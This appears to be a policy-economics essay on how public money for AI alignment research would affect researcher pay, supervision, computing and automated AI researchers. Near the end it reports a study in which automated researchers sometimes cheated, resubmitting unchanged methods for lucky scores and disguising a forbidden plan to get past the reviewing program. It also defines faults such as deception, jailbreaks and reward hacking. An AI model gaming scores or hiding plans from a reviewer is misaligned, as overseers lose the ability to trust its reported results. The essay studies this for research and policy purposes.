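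Other writers borrow the Manhattan Project name without giving a budget. Judd Rosenblatt, who runs the company AE Studio, argues in the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *How Trump can make AI safe* for "massively increased funding" of unconventional alignment ideas. An online forum post, *Funding the AI alignment institute, a Manhattan project scale for AI alignment*, describes an institute with hundreds to thousands of staff. It would also hire people away from work on making models more capable, to slow that work down. The Washington Examiner's *An AI agent just broke containment. Congress needs a $3 billion response* (2026) does give a sum, in its headline.

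American politicians are discussing much smaller amounts. According to *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), Congress last gave NIST $55 million for AI research, including $10 million for CAISI. FedScoop reports that a bill would give CAISI $20 million a year, though Representative Obernolte thinks it will need closer to $100 million. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, recommends at least $84 million. Because CAISI mainly tests models, only part of this money would pay for alignment research.

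Britain already has public programmes of about this size. Its Alignment Project has grown from £15 million to £27 million, and its research agency ARIA has £59 million for Safeguarded AI, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. Larger sums are politically possible when a government considers the subject urgent. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) describes federal commitments to the use of AI in science.

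Aaron Dorshow wants Congress to pass the Reliable AI Research Act. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Preventing the Next Hugging Face Hack*, he cites the NIH as a case where public money increased patenting without crowding out private investment. But the best NIH evidence comes from shifts of money between areas of medicine, whereas a new alignment programme would raise demand for researchers across a whole field.

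### An estimate for the whole field

Nobody has measured η, the supply elasticity, for alignment researchers, so all the inputs are illustrative. The example is a field of 600 people who earn $300,000 on average, or $180 million a year in total. The government adds $90 million, close to what Obernolte and the Institute for Progress want for CAISI, and spends it all on researchers' pay. Other employers keep their pay budgets the same.

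| η | Average pay | Researchers in the programme | Researchers elsewhere | Total in the field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | $421,000 (+40%) | 214 | 428 | 642 (+7%) |
| 1 | $367,000 (+22%) | 245 | 490 | 735 (+22%) |
| 3 | $332,000 (+11%) | 271 | 542 | 813 (+36%) |

The programme hires more than 200 researchers in every row, so a minister could call it a success even where many of them come from other employers. With η at 0.2, other employers lose 172 people, and each researcher added to the field costs $2.1 million a year. With η at 3, each costs about $420,000.

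Other employers' budgets will probably change too. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion to causes that include technical work on resilience to AI. If donors added $90 million for alignment pay in the same year as the government, the donor and government money together would double the field's pay bill. With η at 0.2, pay would rise by 78% and the number of researchers by 12%.

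The estimate is unreliable for the largest proposals. If Fox's $3.5 billion were all spent on pay, the field's pay bill would be about 20 times as large. Even with η at 1, average pay would have to reach about $1.4 million. No study of researchers' pay covers a change close to that size, so a programme this large would have to spend most of its money on computing or take many years to grow.

### Research leads and juniors

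A single η also ignores the difference between research leads and the people they supervise. Suppose the same 600 people are 120 leads earning $500,000 and 480 juniors earning $250,000, so that each lead supervises four juniors and the pay bill is still $180 million. Suppose also that η is 0.2 for leads, who take years to train, and 3 for juniors.

If the government raises the pay bill for both groups by half, the field gains about 8 leads and 171 juniors. The new leads can supervise only 34 of those juniors, which leaves 137 without a supervisor. The supervised part of the field grows by 7%, as it would if η were 0.2 for everyone. Some of the 137 would still do useful work on their own, so 7% is a cautious estimate.

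A government that anticipated this problem would spend more on leads. If it kept to four juniors per lead, $90 million would add 16 leads and 65 juniors, a rise of 13.5%. But to attract the 16 leads, leads' pay would have to rise by 88%, to about $940,000. Three quarters of the money would go to leads, mostly as raises for the 120 already in the field.

Training more leads looks much cheaper. At the original pay, 16 more leads would cost $8 million a year instead of $68 million. The government could spend over $3.5 million a year training each of them before this became the more expensive option, although it would have to wait for them to finish training.

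Better supervision could help sooner. If each lead could supervise five juniors instead of four, the field could employ 120 more juniors without any new leads. Juniors' pay would rise by about 8%, and the pay bill would rise by $42 million. That would leave $48 million of the government's money, or $400,000 per lead, for research managers, software or anything else that helps leads manage a fifth junior.

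### Whether laboratories would outbid the state

Frontier AI companies can afford to match almost any public offer. If their safety researchers, of whom there are about 90, earn $400,000 each, doubling their pay would cost $36 million a year, while Meta alone spends tens of billions on AI. The companies can also offer equity, and they have good reason to keep people who understand their models.

In the earlier field of 600 with one η of 0.2, if other employers raise pay enough to keep all their staff, the government's $90 million hires only 120 people, at about $750,000 each. The other employers pay nearly $270 million more for the staff they already had. The field grows by 20%, more than in the earlier estimate, because the higher pay attracts more newcomers. But non-profits couldn't afford their share of the $270 million. They would lose researchers while the laboratories kept theirs, so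 the public programme would weaken some of the independent groups that check the companies' work.

One argument for a higher η is that many people want to enter the field. MATS turns away most of its applicants, and a government doesn't have to raise pay to attract people who are already applying. Physicists, mathematicians and software engineers can retrain, and many would accept less than a company offers because they think the work is important.

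Public pay scales also limit bidding, because a body like the UK AI Security Institute can't offer more than its top salary. If nobody suitable will work for that, the post stays empty and the money stays unspent. This keeps public money from going into higher salaries, but it doesn't produce any research. The limit doesn't apply when a government gives grants to non-profits such as METR, which set their own salaries.

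The evidence suggests that money for junior researchers would buy more research, because there are far more capable applicants than posts. It also suggests that money for research leads would mainly raise their pay, because someone who retrains this year can't direct a team next year, and leads willing to accept lower pay for the mission may already have left the laboratories.

### Computing

Computing is the easiest input to expand quickly. Public spending of $1 billion on it would be less than 0.3% of what Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta spent on AI in 2025, so it should hardly affect prices.

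Researchers outside companies are short of computing power. The US government lends them some through the National AI Research Resource, but according to Lawfare this meets only a fraction of demand. Lawfare cites an estimate that companies invest about $23,000 in AI for every dollar that goes to the programme. A national commission had recommended $32 billion for AI research outside defence by the 2026 fiscal year, and actual spending was about a tenth of that.

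Hammond's plan would use computing on a different scale. He estimates that OpenAI spent at most $200 million to train its 2023 model GPT-4. Three billion dollars would pay for 15 such runs, or fewer if the models were much larger, as Hammond wants. A team would still have to study each model, so the plan would increase demand for leads as well as for computing.

### AI systems that do alignment research

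Computing power can also run AI systems that do research themselves. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) built automated researchers from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and tested how well they could repair small open models.

The automated researchers worked on ten faults: sycophancy (giving in to a user's false belief), jailbreaks (obeying disguised harmful requests), prompt injection (following instructions hidden in a document), power seeking, deception, hallucination, social bias, privacy violations, concealing uncertainty, and reward hacking (exploiting a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants).

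For each fault, four AI agents first surveyed the published research. Five automated researchers then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours and shared their results. Each one proposed a training method, described it in a short paper, and trained the faulty model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. A separate program then scored the result on three to five public benchmarks. It rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions. The researchers couldn't copy answers from a stronger model or see the test questions.

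For all ten faults, the top-scoring method also improved results on a benchmark that the automated researchers had never seen. Leading methods still worked when Chen and colleagues applied them to models up to 4.7 times as large. The repaired models behaved better in almost all of the simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour.

For comparison, 28 human researchers submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the faults. They had worked on technical AI safety for 2.5 years on average, and all had published on at least one of the ten faults. They had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven faults, after an average search of 6.4 hours. According to Anthropic, it closed 85% of the gap between the original score and a perfect one for deception, while the human researchers closed 20%.

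That contest was uneven, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The human researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the automated ones made roughly 150 scored attempts at each fault. Picking the best of 150 noisy scores also makes the winner look better than it is. Researchers at frontier laboratories, with more time and stronger incentives, might have done better.

The cost difference is harder to dismiss. An automated researcher costs about $4 an hour in model fees, while Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers $150 an hour. Five automated researchers working for 6.4 hours therefore cost $128, compared with up to $1,200 for one person's eight hours. Neither total includes the cost of graphics processors.

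Earlier Anthropic work suggested the same. In *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic studied whether models could speed up research on supervising AI systems that are smarter than people. The Institute for Progress reports that in an Anthropic project on an open AI safety problem, models improved performance by 97% in five to seven days, compared with 23% for two human researchers.

Automated researchers could ease the shortage of juniors considerably, since they search the literature, run experiments and write up results. Running a thousand of them all year would cost about $35 million in model fees. A lead can also direct far more automated researchers than the four juniors each lead directs in the earlier example.

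Automated researchers might even replace part of a research lead's work. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from ideas written by human researchers and let the automated researchers choose their own direction in another 30. The two sets did about equally well, so an experienced person may add little by choosing the method for repairing a known fault. But all the runs began with a survey of human research, so the result doesn't mean that human ideas were unnecessary.

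People still had to choose the ten faults, check that the benchmarks measured them, and write the rules. An automated researcher has no score to improve when a fault is new or rare and no benchmark exists. Chen and colleagues cite Bowkis and colleagues' argument that automated research can be dangerous on problems where human judges might miss its mistakes. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether their repairs survive extensive further training.

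Someone also has to check for cheating. Chen and colleagues found it in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the system resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a lucky score, but in some it disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewing program. A system that tried harder to hide its cheating would be more difficult to catch. A lead who spent 20 minutes on each of the 1,601 short papers would need about 13 working weeks. She could instead read only the best few for each fault, but she would have to rely on the scores to pick them.

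Leads would probably become scarcer at first. When experiments are cheap, someone who can decide what to measure and recognise a misleading result is more valuable, and employers will bid more for that person. The shortage would ease only if AI systems learned to do this too, and checking whether they had would require good leads.

### What changes when a researcher leaves a laboratory

In another experiment, Chen and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 5 to train an early, unreleased version of Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the Opus model scored 65% on alignment, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released after its full alignment training. Few people outside Anthropic could have run this experiment, because it required access to an unreleased commercial model. A researcher who left the company for a public institute would probably have to give up this kind of work.

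She could continue much of the rest. The main experiments used open models and short training runs on a single processor, and Chen and colleagues published their code. A public institute may also have better access in some respects. For example, several companies let the AI Security Institute test models before release.

Moving from a company to a public institute might improve a researcher's choice of problems. Hammond argues that companies have little reason to spend hundreds of millions of dollars training models that are easier to understand but perform worse. He also thinks that deliberately training a model to behave badly, to see how that happens, is too risky for a private company. A public institute could do both, and could publish results that embarrass a company. But the researcher would lose some influence over products, because a company can put its own researchers' fixes straight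 into its next model.

The effect on alignment research also depends on what the laboratory does with her post. If it gives the post to an engineer who had been making models more capable, the field gains a researcher. If it closes the post, the number of alignment researchers stays the same, and the public gets different research instead of more. The move does the most harm when her project needed unreleased models and nobody takes it over.

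### Choosing between designs

Higher salaries work fastest, but in the example above each extra lead costs more than $4 million a year, which is hard to justify as a general policy.

Fellowships add junior researchers cheaply, but they add little research if nobody can supervise the graduates. A government could instead fund longer fellowships that let promising researchers lead small teams, though some of these researchers would later leave for frontier laboratories.

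Computing grants raise pay the least. Professors who already lead research groups can use them without changing jobs, and access to large models may attract people who wouldn't come for a public salary. The British Alignment Project also gives its grantees expert advice, which would be much harder to expand than computing grants.

With a prize, the government pays only for success and doesn't have to decide whom to hire. The Institute for Progress wants donors to fund prizes for technology that can verify what AI developers are doing. But if 20 equally good teams compete for $10 million, each wins only $500,000 on average, enough to pay two of the juniors in the example for a year. Teams also need money before they win, which favours companies. A fair prize needs a clear measure of success, so prizes suit the problems that automated researchers can already work on cheaply. A prize for a benchmark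 that reveals an unknown fault would be more useful, though experienced people would have to judge the entries.

Gradual growth fits the slow supply of leads and avoids a bust like the one that followed the NIH doubling. With four juniors to each lead, the extra $90 million a year would support 177 more researchers, instead of 81, if five years of steady growth raised η for leads from 0.2 to 1. A government could start with $10 million over two years for each of several topics. *Expert Survey* (2025) used that amount to identify areas of AI reliability and security research where modest funding would bring substantial gains. The government could then give the groups that did well long-term funding, like the $10 million to $50 million a year that the Institute for Progress proposes for independent institutions that use AI in science. A lead is more likely to hire permanent staff with long-term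 funding than with a grant that may never be renewed.

The main objection to gradual growth is that there may not be time for it. The Institute for Progress cites estimates from the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic that AI systems will fully automate AI research by 2028. If those estimates are right, a lead who finishes training in 2031 will arrive too late for the most important work. Company leaders have their own reasons to predict fast progress, but a government can prepare for it without being certain they are right. It could immediately buy computing and access to automated researchers, pay for research managers so that existing leads can supervise more people, and add posts as new leads become available.
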